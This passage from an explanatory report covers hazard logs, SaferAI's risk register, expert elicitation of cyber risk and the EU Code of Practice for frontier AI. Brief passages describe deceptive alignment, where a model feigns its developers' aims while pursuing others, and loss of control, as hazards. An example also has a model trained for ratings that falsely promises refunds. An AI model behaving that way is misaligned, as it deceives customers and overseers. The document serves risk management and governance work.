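Feakins, Habli and Morgan, whose definitions of hazard and risk opened the discussion of hazard logs, think the frontier AI field has borrowed too selectively from safety engineering. They criticize how the field uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They say frontier safety cases focus almost entirely on deployment, when the developer tests the finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. By contrast, they argue, aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in the safety argument.

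The charge is partly fair. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise, including a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, briefly discusses earlier stages. The comparison with aircraft is also limited. Developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it, so they can't complete the argument for its safety until the model exists.

Still, their point matters for a hazard log, because if a developer opens an entry a week before release, it's too late to choose different training data. Feakins and colleagues add that a separate tracking system can link to the log and assign the actions, but they don't show a filled-in log. Their worked example is a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims and the evidence for each.

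The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level down has two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and CBRN capabilities. The developer has to show controls for each event during development, at deployment and afterwards.

Under the definitions that Feakins and colleagues use, a model's knowledge of pathogens is a hazard rather than an event, because it is a potential source of harm. The hazardous event would be someone obtaining usable instructions. A log needs both because the mitigations differ. Filtering the training data reduces the knowledge, while blocking certain answers leaves the knowledge in place but makes it harder to extract.

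Their chain for CBRN risk starts with training data that the developer can't fully clean, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A risk owner then accepts the remaining risk.

But in their example, the owner accepts the risk of greater sycophancy, a side effect that belongs in a separate entry. Nobody in the chain accepts the residual risk that the model will still help someone make a weapon, which is the most important one to record.

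Suppose training stops 98 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a further guardrail stops 9 of every 10 that get through. Then 1 request in 500 succeeds, and someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A risk owner would therefore need the log to record how many attempts the developer allows before it closes an account, and whether the person can open another.

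### Is a badly specified goal always a hazard?

A goal is misspecified when developers train a model towards a target that differs from what they want. Feakins and colleagues consider this a well-established hazard, but leave open whether it counts as a hazardous event when the damage is less than catastrophic. They question the catastrophic threshold, which comes from earlier work on frontier safety cases.

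*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses two software accidents, neither involving a model's goals, to show that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. In 2012, a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. With a damage threshold of $1 billion, CrowdStrike's update would count as a hazard but Knight Capital's release would not, even though both companies released a faulty change through a privileged channel. Much of the difference in damage came from where the software was running.

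So the threshold doesn't belong in the definition of a hazard. The same is true of a goal. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model to earn high ratings, and it learns to promise refunds that the company doesn't offer. The harm is small until the company lets the model issue payments. If the log had left the problem out as too minor, the company would have no entry to reopen once the model could issue payments.

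An entry called "misspecified goal" would apply to every model and never close, because nobody specifies a goal perfectly. Ziosi and colleagues class misspecified objectives among risk sources that are not inherently harmful, alongside poor data quality and unclear decision-making authority. That suggests a narrower entry that names the goal, the behaviour it produces and the setting where that behaviour could do harm, as the refund example does.

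The threshold is still useful for deciding who has to act. In the Codex scheme, an occasional minor hazard needs no management review, while a catastrophic hazard with the same probability requires operations to stop. The log can include both, but a safety case about catastrophes can reasonably leave out the minor one if it states the cut-off and who chose it.

### When the system has no fixed surroundings

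All these methods need a system to analyse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the specific hazards depend on the control structure and design details. The business analyst's tool has both, but a general-purpose model offered to millions of customers has no single control structure, because each customer builds a new one around it.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes this furthest. It argues that models cannot be safe in isolation, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, it recommends building something simpler that engineers can analyse. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion about policing. Researchers were able to build up evidence about predictive policing because each task was narrow. A police force that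 adopts a general-purpose model has no such evidence, so it has to attempt original research if it takes safety seriously.

One answer is to narrow the system's scope. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which Khlaaf first released in 2023, borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including the role of the humans around it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes building agents for specific tasks, using STPA to find the hazards, and setting strict rules on where information can flow. Both approaches make analysis possible again, but they give up some of the generality that customers are paying for.

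A provider also has a control structure of its own. Mylius lists input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response, and an analyst can examine how these interact without knowing every customer. The provider's own use of its models is even easier to analyze, because the users and tools are its own. But outsiders have trouble analyzing even that. Carlucci and colleagues had to reconstruct a generic developer from public documents. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case received no model of the system or its environment, and couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people.

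These methods therefore seem to work for systems, and for the part of a model's surroundings that the provider runs. Beyond that, the provider can only log assumptions, such as "a person reads every answer before anyone acts on it". If a hospital connects the model directly to its prescribing software, that assumption is false, and the provider may never find out.

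## SaferAI's proposed risk register

Hazard analysis explains how a system could cause harm, but it doesn't supply the owner, residual risk or status that a register records. In February 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, proposed a register that focuses on those fields. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes it as a continuously updated record that shows every employee of an AI developer the current status of each risk. The register takes up a small part of the paper, and its fields are suggestions. Much of the rest explains how a developer would fill them in.

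### Six fields for each risk

Every risk the developer identifies gets an entry with six fields:

1. Risk owner: a named senior manager in the company.
2. Risk level: the inherent risk (before mitigation) and the residual risk, both for the company's riskiest model.
3. Key risk indicators (KRIs): measurements that stand in for the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test.
4. Mitigation status and key control indicators (KCIs): the safeguards in place, and measurements of how well they work.
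5. KRI/KCI mapping: the control the company needs at each level of the risk indicator, and the residual risk it then expects.
6. Action plan: what the company will do in the short and medium term, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

Campos and colleagues want a chief risk officer in addition to the risk owners. The officer would run the process and challenge the owners' decisions but never own a risk, so that the person who decides to release a model doesn't also judge whether that decision was sound.

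The most important KRI is usually a model's capability, so a KRI threshold is often what developers already call a capability threshold. Other KRIs track changes outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models, or new tools that make an existing model more useful to them. An entry can therefore need attention even when the developer has changed nothing.

KCIs cover containment, deployment and assurance. A containment indicator might measure how hard it would be to steal the model, and a deployment indicator how many conversations a month get past its safeguards. Assurance indicators are for models already able to cause harm, where the developer needs positive evidence that they won't. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a neural network researchers can reverse-engineer, but acknowledge that in early 2025 no method gave strong guarantees for large language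 models.

### Tolerance, capability and control

The KRI/KCI mapping connects the other fields. It starts from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to express in money or lives, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability, for example a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

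The idea of setting a risk tolerance comes from industries such as aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failure conditions to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI as well. Because no regulator had done so when they wrote, they ask developers to choose and document their own. They argue that developers already set a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but that most outsiders can't tell what it is.

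Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the tolerance is a 1% chance of disaster per year and a model would create a 4% chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least three quarters of the risk. If a more capable model would create a 10% chance, its safeguards have to remove at least nine tenths. If the best available safeguards can remove only three quarters, the developer can't go beyond the capability that corresponds to a 4% chance.

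Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in that last position often, because few mitigations exist for the most severe risks. Developers can then adjust only capability. A developer that can't reach the control level it needs has to pause development until it can.

The tolerance also works as a risk budget. A company that wants a better coding model can allot more of its budget to cyberattacks, but must then accept less risk elsewhere. This is a sensible way to make one company choose between risks, but it is harder to apply across an industry. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. If ten developers each allowed themselves a 1% chance of disaster per year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10% per year. Someone would have to divide the budget between companies, which is another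 reason to want a regulator.

### An illustrative entry for cyberattacks

In the paper's example of the mapping, which it labels as fictional, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The paper's wording is damages "below $500M", but the sentence only makes sense as a limit on the chance of damage that large.) Cybench is a set of 40 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The security levels come from a report by the research organisation RAND and describe which kinds of thieves a developer could stop from stealing its model.

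In the illustrative entry below, the 60%, the security level, the 1% and the $500 million come from the paper's example, and everything else is invented.

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Attackers use one of the company's models to cause at least $500 million in economic damage in a year |
| Risk owner | Chief product officer |
| Risk level (riskiest model) | Inherent: 4% per year. Residual: 0.8% per year |
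| KRIs | Cybench score: 62% (threshold 60%). Outside reports of criminals using language models: rising |
| Mitigation status and KCIs | Security level 3: reached, and an outside auditor agrees. Hacking conversations that get past the filters: 40 a month (limit 50) |
| KRI/KCI mapping | At 60% or more on Cybench: security level 3, and no more than 50 such conversations a month. Expected residual risk: below 1% per year |
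| Action plan | Security team retests the filters by 1 March. Evaluation team sets the next threshold before the next training run. Budget: two engineers |

The example needs the added limit on conversations because a security level describes protection against theft. A criminal who opens an ordinary account and gets around the model's refusals in conversation hasn't stolen anything, so security level 3 alone would leave the residual risk from that criminal equal to the inherent risk.

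Unlike the infusion pump's entry, this one has no causes, accident sequence or evidence. Campos and colleagues expect the developer to document its risk scenarios separately, so a reader of the register would need a link to them. The entry also stays open for as long as the developer keeps measuring the indicators, which it does during training and after release.

The acceptance test is different too. A fixed tolerance of 1% would let a developer with a risk of 0.8% leave out a cheap filter that would reduce the risk to 0.5%, whereas the British ALARP rule would require the filter.

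### How experts turn test scores into probabilities

Campos and colleagues would convert a Cybench score to a percentage by breaking a risk scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. For example, they might ask which hacking task a model would have to solve before a cybercrime group's chance of planting malware in a large company rose by ten percentage points. Researchers call this structured questioning "expert elicitation", which differs from eliciting a model's abilities.

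A month after the framework appeared, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends tailored phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets in, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the malware step. The baseline was a 25% chance of success without a language model, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

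The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They then compared, discussed and revised their estimates.

The estimates rose from 25% to 30–35% with the models available at the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

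That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth task, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, one of them up from 40%. The two who answered in the other group both said 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought capture-the-flag puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

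The study was small. The workshop lasted two hours, seven experts gave estimates for every task, and Murray and colleagues had to exclude two people who had misread the question. Still, the disagreement seems more informative than the averages. It is about what Cybench measures, so a more precise score or more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

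### From one step to a whole attack

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, notes that researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines them in six steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each one into quantities that experts can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick benchmarks to serve as KRIs, ask experts how the quantities would change at different benchmark scores, and combine the answers.

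For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose a language model increases the number of groups by 10%, the attempts per group by 20%, the success rate from 2% to 3%, and the damage per successful attack by 20%. Expected damage more than doubles, to about $47.5 million a year, although no single factor rises by more than half.

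Experts are unsure of every number, so for each one they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether their reviewers were paying attention. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers would catch gross errors, though it comes from only one expert.

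The method can require up to a month of part-time work on a single scenario from experts who understand both AI and the kind of attack in question.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

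In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because models could already research victims and write personalised emails. In some scenarios AI brought in more attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

In the remaining two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. One explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the estimating method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

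The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times greater when based on the human estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that model can also solve all the easier ones. The human experts weren't entirely consistent either, as one gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty.

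Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which part of an attack defenders should work on first.

The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, so it estimates inherent risk, meaning the risk before the developer's safeguards are counted. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets that access. In the invented example above, AI adds $27.5 million of damage a year. If only one attacker in five could get past the safeguards, and the rest carried on without AI, it would add $5.5 million. A KCI would enter the calculation through this factor, but nobody has yet estimated the factor with this method.

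The study's result also can't be compared directly with the register's tolerance, because the tolerance limits the chance of a $500 million loss, while the study estimates average damage. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a certain loss of $5 million have the same average, but only the first would concern the risk owner in the illustrative entry. The spread in the simulation doesn't provide the missing probability, because it reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average rather than how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

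### Proposals from 2026

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare this method with an alternative that some of them published in January 2026. The alternative uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that feed into it. The SaferAI calculation is also a Bayesian network, but it follows the steps of an attack. The alternative represents the wider situation, including defences and controls, and estimates whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response such as a pause in deployment. In principle, that is closer to what the KRI/KCI mapping needs.

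In a Bayesian network, an item with ten yes-or-no inputs needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, which someone has to supply. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent loops, so it is poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

The comparison draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who broadly agreed that the field needs several kinds of model rather than one. They also wanted developers to list the assumptions behind each estimate and to update the estimates after changes such as the release of a much stronger AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. SaferAI's six fields do not include one for assumptions, but it would be easy to add.

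### How far to trust the estimates

The evidence behind these probabilities is weak, and some of the gaps will be hard to fill. As with other grave AI risks, there is no accident history to check the probabilities against. Even for ordinary cybercrime, records are incomplete because victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely report their failures. Jackson and colleagues add that attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find, which will make the baseline uncertain too. They also say it is circular to ask language models to estimate the risk from language models, especially if future models can infer what the estimates are for.

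Murray and colleagues reply that a specific number is easier to correct than a word like "significant". The pilot supports this, since the numbers revealed the split between the two groups. A number can also be checked against data. If a scenario predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing close to that appears, the developer should review its estimates. That test would be noisy, because attackers, defences and models all change at the same time. Researchers could get a cleaner test by predicting the result of an uplift study before anyone runs it.

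How accurate the estimates need to be depends on their use. Two calculations can give very different estimates of the damage and still both show that filters would reduce it more than account checks, which may be enough for the action plan. The mapping needs more accurate estimates because it is used to determine whether a model is above or below 1%. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, whereas a safety threshold requires an upper bound.

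### When models outgrow the test

In the month the framework appeared, Anthropic's newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could solve about 20% of Cybench. According to figures in the nine-scenario study, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% to 60% by October 2025, so Anthropic's models would have crossed the fictional threshold in about eight months.

Worse, once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, the mapping gives the same risk level for that model and every stronger one, so the entry would stay unchanged while the real risk grew. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. But replacing a benchmark means asking the experts again, and the new one may also be out of date by the time they finish. Jackson and colleagues see more promise in open-ended tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which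 are closer to real-world attacks.

### One entry, several models

The register records only the risk level of the riskiest model. The worst case is arguably what matters when deciding whether to halt development, and a short register is easier to keep up to date. But a developer usually has several models in use, so a single row can mislead.

Suppose a company runs a powerful model on its own servers, behind filters, and has published a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. The powerful model is riskier before mitigation, but the weaker one may be riskier afterwards because users can remove its safeguards. The entry would then show the powerful model's inherent risk next to the weaker model's residual risk, and the difference between them would not measure how much the safeguards reduce risk.

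The single row can also hide a breach of the tolerance. If three models each carry a residual risk of 0.8% per year, the register shows 0.8%, which is within the tolerance. But if different attackers use different models, the total is about 2.4%. If the attackers would all switch to the best model, 0.8% may be right. Giving each model version its own line under the same entry, with its own scores and controls, would solve most of this. The risk owner and scenario could stay the same.

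### A link that nobody can yet demonstrate

Campos and colleagues acknowledge the largest problem in a footnote to the Cybench example, where they say that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish. In their conclusion, they add that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given level of control keeps the risk below the tolerance. The later studies have made the inherent-risk side of the entry more concrete, but they haven't made that demonstration possible.

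A developer can still name an owner, track the indicators and write an action plan. It can also set the 60% threshold by judgment, as long as the entry says so. For the expected residual risk, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure. But if the experts' range runs from 0.2% to 6% and the tolerance is 1%, the comparison can't show whether the risk is within tolerance, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. The register has no field for that decision.

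## The EU Code of Practice and continuous systemic-risk management

Providers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must record and justify their decision to go ahead with a model, send the justification to a regulator, and revisit the decision when something important changes. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duty is legally binding.

### Article 55 and the models it covers

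Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

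Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the companies and people that use a model. A hazard log covers much more. For example, a chatbot telling a patient the wrong dose probably doesn't count as a systemic risk, because a weaker model could make the same mistake, but a hospital's hazard log would still need an entry for it.

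Coverage depends mainly on how much computation is used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. It notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and nine independent experts led its drafting. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) presents the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but acknowledges that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

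Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed at all, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports. A company that stays out still has the Article 55 duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. It can also expect more requests for information than signatories get, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

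### A register in several documents

The safety chapter does not require a single risk register. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of their processes, key decisions and reasons for choosing particular methods, but they "need not" collect these records in one place. They can wait to compile them until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, requests them.

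Together, the documents that the chapter does require serve most of the purposes of a register. A Safety and Security Framework covers the whole company, while a Safety and Security Model Report covers one model, or several if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. The table matches these documents to the fields of a register, using the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

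| Register field | Where the provider records it |
|---|---|
| Risks and their causes | Model Report |
| Accident sequence | Model Report, as the results of risk modelling |
| Risk level | Model Report, both with mitigations and with the model's full abilities drawn out |
| Evidence | Model Report: evaluation results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, available outside reports |
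| Mitigations | Model Report, including their limitations; further detail in separate documentation |
| Owners | Framework |
| Test for acceptable risk | Framework |
| Decision to proceed, with reasons | Model Report |
| Grounds for reopening | Model Report |
| Accidents | Serious incident reports |
| History of changes | Changelogs of the Framework and the Model Report |

The evidence requirement is stronger than in the registers discussed so far. Random samples let the AI Office see what the model wrote in a test, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's score. The two risk levels are close to the inherent and residual risk in SaferAI's register.

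The documents have no single entry that links all the information about one risk. Someone who wants to know how a provider handles cyberattacks has to look up the thresholds in the Framework, the test results in the Model Report and any accidents in the incident reports. The Code does not require a shared reference number or a status for each risk. A provider could still sensibly keep an internal register and write the documents from it.

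The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions to the Model Report. Providers publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### Harmful manipulation, from identification to release

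Before it releases a model, a signatory goes through a full assessment. It starts by compiling a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It then adds four risks that the Code specifies for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
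- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The last of these is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It covers attempts to influence large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. A provider can't leave it off the list just because it considers its model harmless. The example below follows this risk through the process, and its details and numbers are invented.

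**Scenario.** The provider has to describe how the risk could become harm. In this case, a group working for a foreign government sets up fake accounts, and the model uses them to hold private conversations with voters before a close national election. The voters think they are talking to other citizens.

**Background information.** The provider gathers existing information about the risk that isn't specific to its own model. It might read studies of persuasion, look through incident databases and interview voters. Evidence on how much warning labels help would be useful. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at Interface, told Soares that AI can be persuasive even when users know they are talking to a chatbot. If that's right, the provider shouldn't count on labels to remove much of the risk.

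**Evaluation.** The provider runs a randomised trial in which some participants talk to the model for ten minutes about the election, while others talk to it about cooking. The share of participants who change their voting intention is 3 percentage points higher in the election group.

In these tests, the Code requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it, so here they would give the model the same voter profiles and instructions that the foreign group would use. Testers also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the provider searches early and can't find qualified ones, or the model is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed.

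**Risk modelling.** Suppose the group contacts 400,000 voters and a quarter of them reply. That gives 100,000 conversations, and 3,000 people change their minds. If a third of those still hold the new view on polling day, the campaign has changed 1,000 votes. Each vote that moves from the leading candidate to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the campaign could reverse a result decided by fewer than 2,000 votes.

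The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts a range of percentages, a score such as "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". SaferAI's register would need a number. Words are easier to defend than numbers when the data are poor, but they don't show which step in the calculation matters most. In this example, contacting twice as many voters does as much damage as making the model twice as persuasive.

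To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets systemic risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in developers' own policies. Tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but they can also include its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Providers must use tiers for the four specified risks, but can use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them.

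Suppose the provider sets tier 1 at 2 changed minds per 100 people and tier 2 at 5. The model scored 3, so it has reached tier 1. These tiers measure only persuasion, but the risk also depends on how many people the group can reach. A new product feature that let each user run thousands of accounts could raise the risk without moving the model to tier 2. The provider would do better to include reach in the tier definitions, which the Code allows.

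The provider's safety margin must also allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the true result of the trial could be as high as 4, and better prompting might raise it to 5, the provider should treat the model as tier 2. At 5, the campaign would change about 1,670 votes instead of 1,000.

**Mitigation.** Suppose 1,670 changed votes is too many under the provider's own criteria. The provider adds a system that monitors for coordinated accounts and expects it to stop the group after 40,000 contacts, which would leave about 170 changed votes. The Code requires the provider to test important safeguards under attack, so the provider hires a team to try to get around the monitoring. The team spreads the work over more accounts and contacts 200,000 people before the system detects them. The estimate rises to about 830 changed votes, so the safeguard halves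 the harm instead of reducing it by nine tenths as planned.

The provider can go ahead with a model only if it judges each systemic risk, and all of them together, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. In the Model Report, the provider must then justify its decision in detail and describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it.

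The Code sets no maximum probability or level of harm for any of the four risks, so it doesn't determine whether 830 votes is acceptable. Campos and colleagues wanted a regulator to set the risk tolerance, but under the Code the provider chooses the criteria, applies them to its own product and explains why they are good enough. The AI Office can read the explanation and dispute it, but this safeguard works only if somebody there has the time and expertise to notice, for instance, that the tiers ignore reach.

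It's also unclear how anyone would add up the "overall" systemic risk. A provider with "moderate" manipulation risk and "low" cyber risk has no obvious way to combine the two.

### How the assessment stays open

A single assessment of this kind would soon be out of date, so the Code requires lighter checks throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the provider sets in its Framework. A trigger might be a date, a certain amount of training computation, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. The checks can be simple automated tests. If one gives a worrying result, the provider does a deeper assessment or repeats the full process.

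The provider also monitors the model from release until retirement. It can collect feedback from users, watch public forums for signs of misuse, or analyze logs in ways that protect privacy. Unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

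Manipulation is harder to monitor than a power network failure, which the power company would know about. A voter who has changed their mind after a friendly conversation with a fake account has no reason to report it, so the provider would probably have to look for fake accounts rather than wait for complaints.

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. With a conventional hazard log, engineers reopen an entry when they notice a reason to. The Code requires signatories to write down some of those reasons before release, which also gives the AI Office something specific to check.

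If one of those conditions comes true, the provider has to update the report. The Code gives four other examples of grounds for an update, and each could apply to the election scenario:

| Ground for an update | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition in the report comes true | A new trial finds that the model changes more than 5 minds in 100 |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change materially | The model starts to remember earlier conversations with each person |
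| Its uses change materially | A dating app builds its chat feature on the model |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Police find a network of fake accounts that uses a competitor's model |
| Better evidence undermines the assessment | Researchers find that a month of short conversations persuades far more people than one long one |

When a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the change. When an update is required for other reasons, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

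A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than an assessed one for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The other grounds for an update still apply when the schedule doesn't require one, so the discovery of a new kind of attack could require an update even if the model hasn't changed. Without those grounds, the first exception would look too generous, because attackers can find new uses for an unchanged model.

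Each new version of the report has a number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The AI Office gets access within five business days. The Framework also has a changelog, and the provider must review the Framework at least once a year. That review covers whether the Framework is still adequate and any failures to follow it, so a changelog that records only successful tests would be incomplete.

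Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

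The provider sends further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved when the provider has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This is the Code's closest equivalent to closing a hazard. The drafters note that information about the lead-up to an incident can be lost before anyone knows the incident has happened, so they expect providers to keep relevant records in advance. People have long made the same argument for keeping hazard logs.

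### Relying on an earlier assessment

The Code allows a shortcut for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that the provider can compare with a safe reference model. This can save a company that releases many models from repeating a lot of work.

The reference model must have completed the full process or been on the market before the Code's publication. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it raises no materially different scenario, scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Small gains in capability don't disqualify it if they don't materially increase the risk.

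If a large model changes the minds of 3 people in 100 and a smaller model derived from it changes the minds of 2, the provider can skip another outside evaluation of the smaller model for the risk in question, and may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. This seems sensible, because another evaluation would add little.

There are two weak points. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, unless the provider has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Second, a provider could use each newly accepted model as the reference for the next. If persuasion started at 3.0 minds per 100 and rose by 0.2 with each of ten releases, each step might look minor, but the last model would score 5.0 and reach tier 2. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

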